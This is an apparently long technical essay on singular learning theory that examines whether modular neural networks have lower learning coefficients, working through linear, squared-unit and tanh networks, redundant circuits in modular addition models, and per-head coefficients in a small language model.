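On its own, S is lowest when the whole network is one module, since no links are then cut. A companion paper, *The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024), avoids this by using the Leiden algorithm, a standard method for finding clusters in graphs. The algorithm looks for modules with more internal links than one would expect by chance, so putting everything in one module gains nothing. Each link is weighted by the logarithm of the ratio of its strength to a cutoff. The cutoff is the strength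 of the weakest link that the network needs to stay accurate, found by removing links in order of strength. The paper calls the procedure a first proof of concept.

One approximation is that the algorithm counts links, whereas the argument depends on the number of signals. For example, suppose one activation feeds 20 units in another module with a strength of 0.1 each, and those units affect separate outputs. At ε = 10⁻⁴, the 20 links have a total score of 20. But preserving the activation is a single constraint, with a combined strength of √(20 × 0.01) ≈ 0.45 and a score of only 1.65. According to the companion paper, it would be better to count the activations that must be removed to disconnect two modules, but this takes too much computation.

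### When the costs do not add

The score counts every signal equally at full strength, regardless of how many weights compute it. It also treats the strengths of different links as comparable, but they depend on the units of the signals. In the first example, making q ten times larger and w ten times smaller leaves the output unchanged but lowers the link's score. A fair comparison needs signals on a common scale, or strengths measured by their effect on the output.

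Another assumption is that the loss rises with w², which requires M₂ to respond smoothly and roughly in proportion to the signal. If M₂ squares a signal that is zero in the reference network, the loss rises with w⁴ instead, and the cutoff becomes ε^(1/4). At ε = 10⁻⁴, that raises the cutoff from 0.01 to 0.1. If M₂ instead amplifies its input tenfold, the cutoff at the same ε drops from 0.01 to 0.001.

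Many weak links can matter together even if each would be harmless alone. Suppose 100 links of strength 0.01 each carry a signal that has its own weight and can change by up to 1 in either direction. At ε = 10⁻⁴, the rule gives a total of zero effective parameters. But if all the signals change by 1, the loss is 0.01, a hundred times the tolerance. The changes that stay within tolerance form a 100-dimensional ball, which fills a fraction V of about 10⁻⁷⁰ of the cube of possible changes. Using log V / log ε, this corresponds to about 35 effective parameters.

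The figure is so high because a single tolerance covers all the links together. A Bayesian learner instead weights settings by e^(−nL), which splits into one factor per link. With n = 10,000, the same 100 links add about 6 effective parameters rather than 35.

Signals that depend on the same weights break the addition in the other direction. Let M₁ have two weights, q₁ and q₂, and send two signals through links of strength 0.1:

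v₁ = q₁x and v₂ = (ρq₁ + √(1 − ρ²)·q₂)x

The number ρ measures how much the signals overlap in the weights they use. Rotating the weights turns the two constraints into independent ones with strengths 0.1·√(1 + ρ) and 0.1·√(1 − ρ), and the rule applies to each of these. At ε = 10⁻⁴:

| Overlap ρ | Independent strengths | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 and 0.100 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.122 and 0.071 | 0.97 |
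| 0.9 | 0.138 and 0.032 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.141 and 0 | 0.58 |

The error is larger for strong links. With two links of strength 1 and complete overlap, the score is 2 effective parameters, but the correct figure is 1.08.

The overlap in weights is different from a correlation between the signals' values. If M₁ computes two signals from separate weights, their contributions add even when the signals are equal on every input. The determinant formula handles overlap correctly because it multiplies the independent strengths after the rotation. But it needs the full matrix of constraints, whereas the graph has only one number per link.

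Bushnaq and colleagues expect constraints in real networks to be completely independent only rarely, and offer the logarithmic sum as a starting guess.

### Choosing the tolerance

They also describe the choice of ε as an open problem and suggest choosing it to suit the question. For example, if researchers train several networks on the same task from different random starts, the tolerance could be about as large as the variation between the networks. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* used a tolerance of about 0.5 for the Pythia language models, because its plots of loss against the degree of compression bend sharply where the loss has risen by that much. Other values gave similar results. This tolerance is far looser than one of order 1/n.

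When researchers estimate λ by sampling, the product nβ plays roughly the same role as 1/ε. With a million data points, the standard choice β = 1/log n gives nβ ≈ 72,000. Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, report using nβ = 10 for a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, which corresponds to a tolerance of around 0.1. They proved that, under certain conditions, sufficiently fine patterns in the data, such as rare pairs of words, barely affect the estimates. Raising β would make the estimates sensitive to rarer patterns.

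Their theorem requires the largest curvature of the loss to stay below about 30 at the settings they report. They found no measurements of this curvature for large language models, but they cite a value of 150 for a trained image classifier.

The sampler's pull toward the trained weights creates a further cutoff. With their settings, a direction whose Hessian eigenvalue is h adds

½ · h/(h + 30)

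to the estimate, instead of ½, if the sampler has time to settle. This is MacKay's formula again, with z = 30. The link of strength 1 in the first example has h = 2, so it would add only 0.03. The theorem applies only where h is below 30, and there the pull removes more than half of every quadratic direction's contribution. Weakening the pull or lowering nβ also has a risk, because the sampler may wander into the neighbourhood of another solution.

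*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) ran into this problem when it measured the low-loss volume within a small set of weight directions. The pull outweighed the slight curvature, so the absolute estimates could not distinguish a quadratic minimum from a more degenerate one. The paper also estimated one coefficient at three values of β and extrapolated to remove the effect of a finite tolerance. This extrapolation makes sense for estimating λ itself, but if it worked perfectly, it would also restore every weak link's full contribution to λ.

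*SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, an essay critical of how researchers apply singular learning theory, gives a reason to doubt that a natural tolerance exists. The singular values of trained weight matrices often follow a power law, with the i-th largest roughly i^(−α) for α between 0.3 and 0.5. In the essay's example of learning to factor such a matrix into two others, treating the small singular values as zero and the large ones as clearly separate gives the wrong free energy, because there is no gap between the small values and the large ones.

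If link strengths followed the same law with α = 1/2, the number of links above the cutoff √ε would be about 1/ε. That would be about 1,000 links at ε = 10⁻³ and 10,000 at ε = 10⁻⁴, with no obvious choice of cutoff. A division into modules would then be more credible if it stayed the same over a wide range of tolerances.

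## Networks in which every connection may vary

So far we have held the cross-connections between modules at their reference values, which are zero when the modules are separate. Training can change every weight, so which solutions it favours depends on the learning coefficient λ with all weights free. Bushnaq and colleagues did not work out what further free directions the cross-connections may add, so they do not claim that greater separation between modules generally lowers the effective parameter count. For example, non-modular solutions may far outnumber modular ones in most real loss landscapes, and the solution with the lowest effective parameter count may be non-modular.

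Exact values of λ are known for a few kinds of network with all weights free, so for these we can check whether modular solutions have a lower λ than non-modular ones.

### A linear network with eight weights

In a linear network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, a 2-by-2 matrix A turns the inputs into hidden activations and a second matrix B turns these into outputs, so the network multiplies its input by BA. If the inputs are uncorrelated and each has an average square of 1, the behavioural loss is ‖BA − C‖², where C is the reference network's value of BA. This loss is the sum of the squared changes in the four entries of the product.

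Suppose C is diagonal with nonzero entries c₁ and c₂, so that each output depends on one input. If we hold the cross-connections at zero, A and B are diagonal too, and the loss is

(b₁a₁ − c₁)² + (b₂a₂ − c₂)²

Each term is zero along a hyperbola and has λ = 1/2. The network has λ = 1 by the sum rule, so it has four weights but only two effective parameters.

Now let all eight weights vary. Small changes δA and δB change the product, to first order, by

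δB·A + B·δA

Because C is invertible, A is too, so setting δA = 0 and δB = M·A⁻¹ produces any small change M in the product. The map from weights to products is therefore locally onto, meaning that weights near the reference weights can produce every matrix near C. We can then choose new coordinates for the eight weights, four of which are the entries of BA and four of which do not affect the output. In these coordinates the loss is a sum of four squares, so λ = 2. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* proves more generally that if the map from weights to the function's coefficients is locally onto, and the loss has a regular quadratic minimum in those coefficients, then λ is half the number of coefficients.

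This argument does not require C to be diagonal, so λ = 2 at every solution for every invertible target. If C is the identity, one solution sets both A and B to the identity, which gives two separate modules. In another solution, the first hidden unit adds the two inputs and the first output subtracts the second input again. These two networks have the same architecture and compute the same function, so their λ values can be compared fairly, and the values are equal. Both networks lie on the same four-dimensional surface of solutions, since multiplying A by an invertible matrix and B by its inverse leaves the product unchanged.

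The value λ = 1 came from leaving out the cost of the cross-connections. At a diagonal solution, the off-diagonal entries of the product are, to first order,

b₁a₁₂ + a₂b₁₂ and b₂a₂₁ + a₁b₂₁

where a₁₂, b₁₂, a₂₁ and b₂₁ are the cross-connections. Both sums must stay at zero, which uses two effective parameters. The other two dimensions are free because a change in one cross-connection can cancel a change in another.

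The value 1 is a restricted learning coefficient, which is the learning coefficient when only some weights may vary. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues note that researchers who estimate such coefficients in transformers have had no exact values to compare their estimates with. Small linear networks can provide some exact values, and they show how far a restricted coefficient can be from the full coefficient, for which every weight may vary.

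### Rank matters and blocks do not

Statisticians call a linear network with one hidden layer reduced-rank regression, because a narrow hidden layer limits the rank of the product. According to *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points* (2024), Aoyagi and Watanabe settled its λ in 2005 for every combination of layer widths and rank. Aoyagi gives the formula for any number of layers. If some layer is exactly as wide as the rank r of the target, it reduces to

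2λ = r · (number of inputs + number of outputs) − r²

For an invertible target in the eight-weight network, this is 2 × 4 − 4 = 4, which agrees with the argument above. The full formula also covers targets of lower rank.

| Target C | Rank | 2λ, cross-connections held at zero | 2λ, all weights free |
|---|---|---|---|
| diagonal, entries 1 and 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| upper triangular, all three entries 1 | 2 | not possible | 4 |
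| diagonal, entries 1 and 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| all four entries 1 | 1 | not possible | 4 |
| zero | 0 | 2 | 3 |

When all weights are free, a diagonal target never has a lower count than another target of the same rank. Rank makes only a slight difference in such a small network. A target of rank 1 has the same λ as an invertible one, but a multiplicity of 2 instead of 1. As Lau and colleagues point out, the formula gives the minimum over all solutions. For the zero target, the count is 3 when both matrices are zero, but 4 when A is zero and B is invertible.

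The effect of rank is clearer in larger networks. With ten inputs, ten hidden units and ten outputs, 2λ is 100 for every invertible target, 94 for a target of rank 5 and 75 for the zero target. If the network multiplies five matrices instead of two, these values become 100, 90 and 60, so additional layers lower 2λ only when the rank is low. For an invertible target made of two separate 5-by-5 blocks, 2λ is 100 with either two or five matrices. With two matrices, it would be 50 if the cross-connections were held at zero.

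*Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) compared the formula with estimates of λ from trained networks. The networks had 100 inputs, 100 outputs and a hidden layer of width r, for 20 values of r from 1 to 100. The formula predicts λ = 100r − 0.5r². The estimates followed a quadratic curve with terms 87.3r and −0.43r², so both coefficients were about 13% to 14% smaller in magnitude than predicted. The shape of the curve supports the formula, but the hidden layer grew along with the rank, so the experiment did not test whether a low-rank solution in a wide network has a low λ.

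Lakkapragada's estimates were also too low for polynomials, which have no hidden layer and, with enough data, no exactly free directions. A likely reason is that high powers of small inputs are tiny (0.5¹⁰⁰ is about 10⁻³⁰), so their coefficients are almost free and a sampler with a finite tolerance misses them. Each dataset also had only 500 points, which leaves some combinations of coefficients exactly free once the degree reaches 500. The paper instead suggests that restricting the inputs to a short interval lets different coefficients produce the same function, but two different polynomials cannot agree on a whole interval.

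A linear network is a limited test of modularity. Suitable rotations of the inputs and outputs make any matrix diagonal, so every linear network computes a modular function in some coordinate system. The example therefore shows only that λ does not depend on whether modules line up with individual inputs and outputs. The same is true of nonlinear networks if the first and last weight matrices are free and the inputs are spread equally in all directions. These matrices can then absorb rotations of the inputs and outputs without changing λ. We need nonlinear hidden units to test whether being modular in some coordinate system lowers λ.

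### The cost of an absent connection

The simplest case has no hidden layer. If the output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with the same kind of inputs as before, the loss is

(w₁ − w₁*)² + (w₂ − w₂*)²

This gives λ = 1 for all reference values, including w₂* = 0. A weight held at zero adds as much to λ as a weight held at any other value, because in both cases the data have to rule out all other values.

Without the second connection, λ would be 1/2. With a million data points and w₂* = 0, a Bayesian learner comparing the two architectures would favour the smaller one by a factor of about 1,000, ignoring constants. A learner whose prior gave positive probability to a weight of exactly zero would do the same. But engineers usually train a single architecture with all its connections. Weight decay corresponds to a smooth prior centred on zero, which does not change λ.

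Setting a weight to zero restricts the parameters less when it leaves other weights without effect, because those weights can then vary freely. For example, a tanh unit might have three incoming weights b and ten outgoing weights a, with inputs spread over a region around the origin.

| Outgoing weights that are nonzero | Incoming weights | Effective parameter count |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | nonzero | 13 |
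| 5 | nonzero | 13 |
| 1 | nonzero | 13 |
| 0 | nonzero | 10 |
| 0 | all zero | 3 |

Setting nine of a unit's ten outgoing weights to zero does not reduce the effective parameter count. The remaining connection still carries the unit's activation to an output, so all three incoming weights matter, and each of the nine zero weights still counts as one effective parameter. When the tenth outgoing weight is also zero, the incoming weights are free. The loss is then roughly proportional to ‖a‖², where a is the vector of outgoing weights, so the count is 10. If the vector of incoming weights, b, is also zero, the loss behaves like ‖a‖²‖b‖². The coefficient of such a product is the smaller of its factors' coefficients, so the count is 3.

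In Kurumadani's upper bound for networks with one hidden layer, as in the earlier example with ten tanh units, each hidden unit that the target function needs counts with all its weights. Under mild conditions, this holds however many of those weights are zero, as long as the unit has at least one nonzero outgoing weight. Only redundant units lower the count. In a network with four inputs, ten tanh units and two outputs, which has 60 weights, the count is at most 36 if the function needs four of the units and at most 28 if it needs two. A modular function therefore has a lower bound only if it needs fewer units.

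Letting a connection vary can even lower λ. Suppose an output is

(u₁² + u₂² + u₃² + y) · x

so that three paths each pass twice through one weight, and a fourth is a direct connection of weight y. If the target is zero and y stays at zero, the loss is proportional to the fourth power of the length of u, which gives a count of 3/2. If y may vary, it can cancel the three squares, and the count falls to 1. The cost of cross-connections therefore has no fixed sign in general, and we have to work it out for each kind of network.

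### Networks of squared units

For units that square their preactivation, *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* derives λ with all weights free. A network with d inputs, K hidden units and p outputs computes p quadratic functions of its inputs. Without biases, the count for a typical solution is

2λ = the smaller of K(d + p − 1) and p·d(d + 1)/2

provided the architecture is not one of the exceptions that the paper calls defective. As with the squared signals earlier, each unit adds its number of weights minus one for rescaling, up to the number of coefficients in the output. Neither expression depends on how many weights are zero.

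Networks with one output follow a different rule, because squared units that feed the same output can be rotated into one another. For example, if two units have preactivations s₁ and s₂ and equal outgoing weights, the output depends on s₁² + s₂², which stays the same when we rotate the pair (s₁, s₂). Unequal outgoing weights allow a similar mixing. Each pair of units provides one such free direction. For K units with biases, where K is less than d, the paper gives

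2λ = K(2d − K + 1)/2 + K + 1

The first term equals Kd − K(K − 1)/2, which is the earlier count minus one for each pair of units. With ten inputs and three units, this term is 30 − 3 = 27, and the biases bring the total to 31. With ten or more units, if the quadratic part of the function has full rank, the total stays at 66, the number of coefficients in a quadratic function of ten inputs.

According to the paper, the general formula's count may be too high for special solutions, and a modular solution can be one of these. For example, a network with four inputs, four squared units and two outputs has 24 weights. Setting the 12 cross-connections to zero divides it into two modules, each with two inputs, two units and one output. If each module needs both its units, the general formula gives a count of 20. But the two units in each module can be rotated into each other without changing the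 other module's output, which is not connected to them. These two rotations remove two effective parameters, so the count is 18.

The rotations survive even though all 24 weights may vary, and they show the mechanism that Bushnaq and colleagues describe. We can see it by adding links:

- If the second output also reads one of the first module's hidden units, rotating that pair changes the second output. The rotation is no longer free, and the count rises to 19.
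- If the second output reads both units in the same proportion as the first output does, it depends only on the first module's output, which the rotation leaves unchanged. The count stays at 18.

The reduction in the count grows with the size of the modules. With 50 inputs, 50 squared units and one output in each of two modules, a typical function has a count of 10,100 and a modular one has 7,650, about a quarter less. A function can also have a low count without being modular. If both outputs are multiples of a single quadratic function that needs all 100 units, every pair of units can rotate, and the count falls to 5,150. In these networks, the count depends on how many pairs of units feed the two outputs in the same proportion, and separating the modules is one way to create such pairs.

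Other activation functions do not allow these rotations. Graziani proved that no such special solutions exist when the hidden units raise their preactivation to the third or a higher power, provided the network has one hidden layer, at least as many inputs as hidden units, and at least as many hidden units as outputs. Unless a layer is degenerate, 2λ is then the number of weights minus the number of hidden units. For squared units, the theorem requires as many outputs as hidden units, so it does not cover the example with four hidden units and two outputs.

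The table compares different kinds of units in the same 24-weight network. Its entries hold when the inputs are spread over a region around the origin and, for the nonlinear networks, when the function can't be computed with fewer than four units.

| Hidden units | Two modules, cross-connections held at zero | The same modules, all weights free | Typical function, all weights free |
|---|---|---|---|
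| linear | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| squared | 6 | 18 | 20 |
| cubed | 8 | 20 | 20 |
| ReLU | 8 | 20 | 20 |
| tanh | 12 | 24 | 24 |

For ReLU units, the values agree with a theorem by Aoyagi, which divides the hidden units into groups and sums the linear formula over the groups. If there are no biases and each unit forms its own group, each unit contributes 4 + 2 − 1 = 5.

In all four nonlinear networks, freeing the 12 cross-connections raises the count by exactly 12, so each absent connection adds one effective parameter when it is allowed to vary. The modular function has a lower count than a typical function only with squared units. With common activation functions such as ReLU and tanh, the modular network has no advantage in this comparison. Layers that multiply two linear functions of their input are closer to the squared case, because a product is a difference of two squares: st = ((s + t)² −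 (s − t)²)/4.

Exact results for deeper nonlinear networks are rare. Graziani's theorem extends to them if every unit raises its preactivation to the same, very high power. With two hidden layers of four units each, the power must exceed 1,296. The count is then again the number of weights minus the number of hidden units, for both modular and non-modular solutions, as long as no unit is inactive or redundant.

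## Modular addition networks with several circuits for one task

In the cases so far, each module had its own job and the network needed all of them. Trained networks sometimes contain several parts that do the same job. If any one of them were enough, the loss would behave like a product of the parts' losses instead of a sum, and the network's coefficient would be that of a single part, however many parts it had. Networks that add numbers modulo a prime are a good place to test this, because researchers know what the parts are and can count them. ("Modular" here refers to the arithmetic and has nothing to do with modules.)

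In addition modulo p, the numbers run from 0 to p − 1 and sums wrap around like hours on a clock, so 30 + 40 modulo 53 is 17. The network receives two of these numbers and has to pick their sum modulo p from the p candidates.

### How trained networks add

*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) summarises the method that earlier studies found inside trained networks. Each network uses a few whole numbers k, called frequencies. For a given k, the first layer places each input a on a circle at the angle 2πka/p. The hidden units combine the two inputs' angles into the sine and cosine of their sum, and each candidate answer c receives the score

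cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

Each frequency contributes a score for a candidate answer c, and this score is largest when c is correct. The network adds up the scores from all its frequencies. The weights that handle one frequency form a circuit, and different circuits occupy different subspaces of the network's activations.

In principle, a network can do modular addition with one frequency. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a ReLU network with cosine-shaped weights and random phases gives the right answer with a probability that approaches 1 as the hidden layer widens, whichever nonzero frequencies it uses. But with a single frequency, the right answer scores only slightly higher than the closest wrong answer. For p = 113, the scores are 1 and 0.9985.

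*Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit* (2026) studies a transformer trained with this p. The transformer's main frequencies are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had the same amplitude, the right answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer would score 2.59, because a wrong answer that scores almost as high as the right one at one frequency scores much lower at others.

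A softmax turns the scores into probabilities, so the size of this gap determines how much more likely the right answer is than the next most likely one. For the right answer to be 1,000 times as likely, the scores must differ by 6.9. Five circuits can produce this difference with an amplitude of 2.9 each, but one circuit would need an amplitude of about 4,500. Weight decay discourages such large amplitudes.

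*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) predicts that the scores of wrong answers fall exponentially as the number of frequencies grows, so a number of frequencies proportional to log p gives a large gap between the scores of the right and wrong answers. It adds that networks can still learn solutions with a single frequency. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes the trained network as a majority vote, in which neurons with different frequencies and phases cancel one another's errors.

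### The 2023 measurements

At a hackathon in Melbourne in October 2023, Panickssery and Vaintrob estimated the learning coefficients of such networks using the sampling method of Lau and colleagues. They published their code as *DevInterp / use of SGLD to estimate learning coefficient*. Their network maps each number to a short vector, multiplies the two vectors by separate weight matrices, adds the results and applies GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. A final matrix produces the p scores. The published example has p = 53, vectors of length 12 and 48 hidden units, for a total of about 4,300 weights.

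For five primes p from 23 to 53, with five training runs each, the estimates lay close to a straight line in p and grew like 8p, twice the 4p that Panickssery and Vaintrob had predicted for a single circuit. One way to arrive at 4p is to count two circle coordinates for each of the p possible inputs and two for each of the p possible answers. Panickssery and Vaintrob had expected to miss by more than a factor of ten, so they counted a factor of two as a success. Their largest network was more than three times the size of their smallest, but its estimates were only slightly higher.

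The factor of two may understate the discrepancy. The paper defines the learning coefficient as an effective parameter count, 2λ, whereas the standard estimator returns λ. If the paper's comparison with 4p used unadjusted estimates, the real discrepancy is a factor of four.

To see what memorisation looks like, they trained the same kind of network on a random commutative operation, a table of arbitrary answers in which the order of the two inputs doesn't matter. Such a table has no pattern beyond this symmetry, so the network has to memorise it. The estimates grew roughly as p², and up to p = 25 almost equalled the number of training examples, 0.8p², apart from a constant offset. At p = 25, 0.8p² is 500, compared with 200 on the 8p line. The quadratic fit was worse for larger p, which they thought was because the networks were too small to memorise the whole table.

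### Four circuits or seven

At p = 53, the networks that learned to add had between 4 and 7 circuits, depending on the run, but their estimates of the coefficient were all within about 10% of one another. If each circuit added the same amount to the coefficient, a network with 7 circuits would have an estimate 75% higher than one with 4.

Panickssery and Vaintrob explained this by treating the circuits as alternative solutions. The parameter settings that keep a given circuit intact form a surface of near-minima, and a network with several circuits lies where several such surfaces cross. The coefficient at the crossing then equals that of a single surface, as with the cross-shaped loss w₁²w₂². The Hessian would instead give a count of zero if one intact circuit is enough, or a count that grows with the number of circuits if it is not.

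They suggested that the estimates were twice as high as predicted because a network needs at least two intact circuits. The idealised loss they wrote down for this situation doesn't give a factor of two, however. With three circuits of one parameter each, of which any two suffice, it is

x²y² + x²z² + y²z²

At the point where all three circuits are intact, λ is 3/4. It would be 1/2 for a single circuit and 1 for two circuits that were both needed. If a network has c circuits, each with the same number of parameters of its own, and needs any k of them, λ is c/(c − k + 1) times the value for one circuit. For k = 2, this factor is 4/3 with four circuits and 7/6 with seven. So needing two circuits would explain why the number of circuits makes little difference, but not why the estimates are so high.

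The number of circuits varied by chance between runs, so other differences between the networks may have hidden its effect. Panickssery and Vaintrob compared circuit counts at the prime 53, but they note that their networks converged less well for primes above 50. They also warn that modular addition is unusually symmetric, has a finite set of possible inputs, and has many possible answers relative to the number of examples, so the results may not carry over to other tasks.

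### Whether one circuit can replace another

The explanation assumes that losing one circuit barely changes the loss. Panickssery and Vaintrob acknowledge a problem with this assumption, since a network with several circuits has a much lower loss than you would expect from its individual circuits.

*The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape* tested the assumption directly on images that each combined a handwritten digit with a pattern. The digit and the pattern carried the same label, so a network could classify an image by either one, and the trained network learned a circuit for each. The experimenters then moved the weights in a direction that kept the digit circuit and destroyed the pattern circuit. The loss rose to about a tenth of the loss of the destroyed circuit on its own, although they had expected it to stay flat.

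The post explains this with an example in which each circuit recognises 90% of images with certainty, guesses among ten labels on the rest, and fails independently of the other. One circuit alone has a loss of 0.1 × log 10 ≈ 0.23. Both fail on only 1% of images, so their combined loss is 0.023. Each circuit therefore provides information the other lacks, even though both do the same task.

Close to the trained network, the loss was approximately quadratic, and the directions that destroyed one circuit were among the more strongly curved. Further out, each circuit had its own canyon of lower loss, which sloped down toward the trained network.

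A simple loss with this shape shows when the coefficients add. Let u and v be the displacements of two circuits from their trained weights, with d parameters each, scaled so that a length of 1 destroys the circuit:

L = ‖u‖²‖v‖² + δ(‖u‖² + ‖v‖²)

Destroying one circuit raises the loss to δ, and destroying both raises it to 1 + 2δ. At tolerances far below δ², the effective parameter count is 2d, as for two separate modules. At tolerances far above δ² but still small, the count falls toward d, as if there were one circuit. As the tolerance goes to zero, the coefficients add for any positive δ, so the circuits can be alternatives only at a finite tolerance.

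Panickssery and Vaintrob expected something similar, predicting three regimes that depend on how strongly regularisation limits the weights. With strong regularisation, the circuits are small and the coefficient should be proportional to the number of circuits. With weak regularisation, the circuits are large and the estimate becomes degenerate. They expected the coefficient to be independent of the number of circuits only with intermediate regularisation. The first prediction makes sense given the amplitudes above, because small circuits can produce a confident answer only together, so losing one raises the loss a lot.

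### An estimate that measures a ratio

Vaintrob later proposed a different explanation in *efficiency spectra and bucket of circuits cartoons*. In it, each circuit has a complexity, which is the amount of information needed to specify it, and lowers the logarithm of the loss. Both quantities add up across circuits. The learning coefficient is the total complexity divided by the total reduction in log loss, so k identical circuits have the same learning coefficient as one.

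This agrees with the definition of λ at a finite tolerance as the slope of log V against log ε. If each circuit lowers log volume by x and log loss by y, the slope is x/y for any number of circuits. The model also explains the growth with p. A generalising circuit has complexity proportional to p and helps on every input, so x/y is proportional to p. Memorising one example adds roughly constant complexity but helps on only one of p² inputs, so x/y is proportional to p².

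Vaintrob reports a surprisingly exact fit to the 2023 measurements, but the model ignores constant factors, so it cannot settle the discrepancy between 4p and 8p. The model would also change what the finding means for additivity. If the circuits were true alternatives, extra ones would not reduce the volume further. Under the ratio explanation, the reductions in volume do add up, and a network with seven circuits occupies a smaller region than one with four, although the estimates are equal. A Bayesian learner's preference depends on both the loss and the volume, so equal estimates would not rule out a penalty for extra circuits.

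### Later tests

In December 2025, Lakkapragada reused the 2023 architecture at p = 53 to study grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later starts to answer new ones correctly. Of 500 networks trained on 40% of the pairs, 168 grokked. Lakkapragada hypothesised that the time to grok depends exponentially on the change in free energy. The slope was in the direction Lakkapragada considered consistent with this, but R² was low. The direction is also weak evidence because the stated formula and the stated sign of the change are inconsistent. Lakkapragada didn't examine the number of circuits.

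Lakkapragada also mentions a sine-wave fitting task on which a wide ReLU network that memorised had a lower estimated coefficient than a linear model built from sines and cosines. The two models had different architectures, and a wide network has many free directions of its own. The gap between p and p² in the 2023 results is more informative because the architecture was the same, although the tasks differed.

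*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* repeated the measurements in 2026 on networks with squared units and squared-error loss. The estimates again grew linearly with p. For a fixed p, they also grew in proportion to the number of hidden units, even though networks of every width learned to generalise. The paper concludes that a wide network is more than a small solution with spare neurons added. The growth with width agrees with the paper's formula for squared units, which here gives λ = K(3p − 1)/2 for K units, but differs from the weak dependence on size measured in 2023. The activation function, the architecture or the sampler settings could explain the difference. The paper didn't compare networks with different numbers of circuits.

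It also tracked the estimates during training, over 100 random seeds with p = 53 and 1,024 hidden units. After the networks had memorised the training examples, the estimate rose to a peak and then declined, while accuracy on new examples climbed and training accuracy hardly changed. The trace of the Hessian, a measure of average curvature, at first moved with the estimate, but once the networks had generalised, the trace began to rise while the estimate kept falling.

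The decline supports the idea that networks move from a more complex solution to a simpler one, but the paper's formulas do not establish it. For this network, they give λ values between about 2,800 and 27,100 for the memorising solution and about 80,900 for the generalising one. The memorising range is for a restricted learning coefficient, which lets only the output weights vary, while the generalising value lets all weights vary. The paper allows that trained networks may effectively use fewer distinct units, but the generalising value would fall below the whole memorising range only if the network used 35 or fewer of its 1,024 units.

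*Grokking as Relational Abstraction Learning in Modular Arithmetic Transformers* (2026) likewise estimates that the coefficient for memorisation is proportional to p². It gets this estimate by counting the solution's active frequency components, and warns that the true coefficient can be much smaller.

### Vaintrob's objection

Vaintrob has since argued, in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, that modular addition doesn't fit the theory behind these estimates. Watanabe's formula attributes the free energy to the neighbourhood of a solution, and it assumes that the number of parameters stays fixed while the amount of data keeps growing. Real networks have so many parameters that, in the worst case, the formula becomes accurate only once the number of data points is exponential in some power of the parameter count. Small imperfections in a solution can also remove its extra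 degeneracy, as the term with δ does above.

The essay's main example is an analysis of modular addition with squared-error loss. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023) did a similar analysis for networks with squared units in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*. They trained with added noise until the weights settled into the distribution that a Bayesian learner would have. In very wide networks with small output weights, each neuron's weights are then drawn independently, and neurons influence one another only through averages over the whole network. As the amount of data grows, some neurons start to learn the structure of the task while the others still fluctuate around zero, and eventually all of them specialise.

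The output is then accurate because the errors of many randomly drawn neurons average out. This accuracy doesn't require any particular arrangement of weights, so Vaintrob concludes that, to a first approximation, the free energy comes from a fixed number of degrees of freedom per neuron. That number is an integral over the distribution of neurons and can be irrational, unlike Watanabe's λ, which is always rational.

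The growth of λ with width found in 2026 fits this account and the formula K(3p − 1)/2 equally well, because both make λ proportional to the number of neurons. Distinguishing them would require accurate absolute values of λ, but according to the 2026 paper, its estimates are meaningful only up to an unknown scale. Rubin and colleagues' calculation also replaces sums over the training data with averages, which removes the difference between memorising and generalising that the 2023 experiment measured.

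Vaintrob still regards the 2023 result as sound. In this view, the estimate can track the description length of the algorithm a network has learned even if no single degenerate solution controls the free energy. The argument for modularity does require such a solution, because it counts the free directions around one. If the weights of each neuron are instead independent draws, the total description length is a sum over neurons, and grouping the neurons into circuits need not change it.

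## Attention heads in a small language model

Researchers could count the circuits in modular addition networks because they already knew what to look for. They usually don't know this for language models, but they can measure parts defined by the architecture, such as attention heads. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each attention head collects information from the current and earlier tokens and adds the result to a vector that all the heads share. If the heads were separate modules, their learning coefficients would add up to the coefficient of all the heads together.

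Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) were the first to estimate a learning coefficient for each head, in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*. Their weight-refined local learning coefficient is a restricted learning coefficient for which only the head's own weights may vary.

### Comparing the parts with the whole

If a head's coefficient is λ, halving the loss tolerance divides the low-loss volume of its weights by 2^λ, so specifying those weights to the stricter tolerance takes λ more bits. Wang and colleagues interpret the coefficient as how much information the head contains about patterns in the data.

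When two parts have one weight each, the sum of their restricted coefficients can be equal to, greater than or less than the coefficient of the whole.

| Loss | Solution | Sum of the two restricted coefficients | λ when both weights vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | origin | 1 | 1 |
| (θ₁θ₂ − c)², with c ≠ 0 | any | 1 | 1/2 |
| w₁²w₂² | origin | 0 | 1/2 |
| a² + b² − ab | origin | 1 | 1 |

Compensation makes the sum too high in the second row, and blocking makes it too low in the third. In the last row, the softmax example with three outcomes, the two weights interact but the coefficients still add up, so equality would not prove that the loss splits.

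In a network with many heads, compensation between some heads could also hide blocking between others. Comparing each pair of heads with its two members individually would be more informative. The model that Wang and colleagues studied has sixteen heads, which form 120 pairs.

Even strong compensation between heads can be hard to detect. That model uses vectors of length 256 and has eight heads per layer, so the usual head size would be 32. A head's value and output matrices then multiply to a 256-by-256 matrix of rank 32. This matrix has 32 × 512 − 32² = 15,360 effective parameters by the formula for linear networks.

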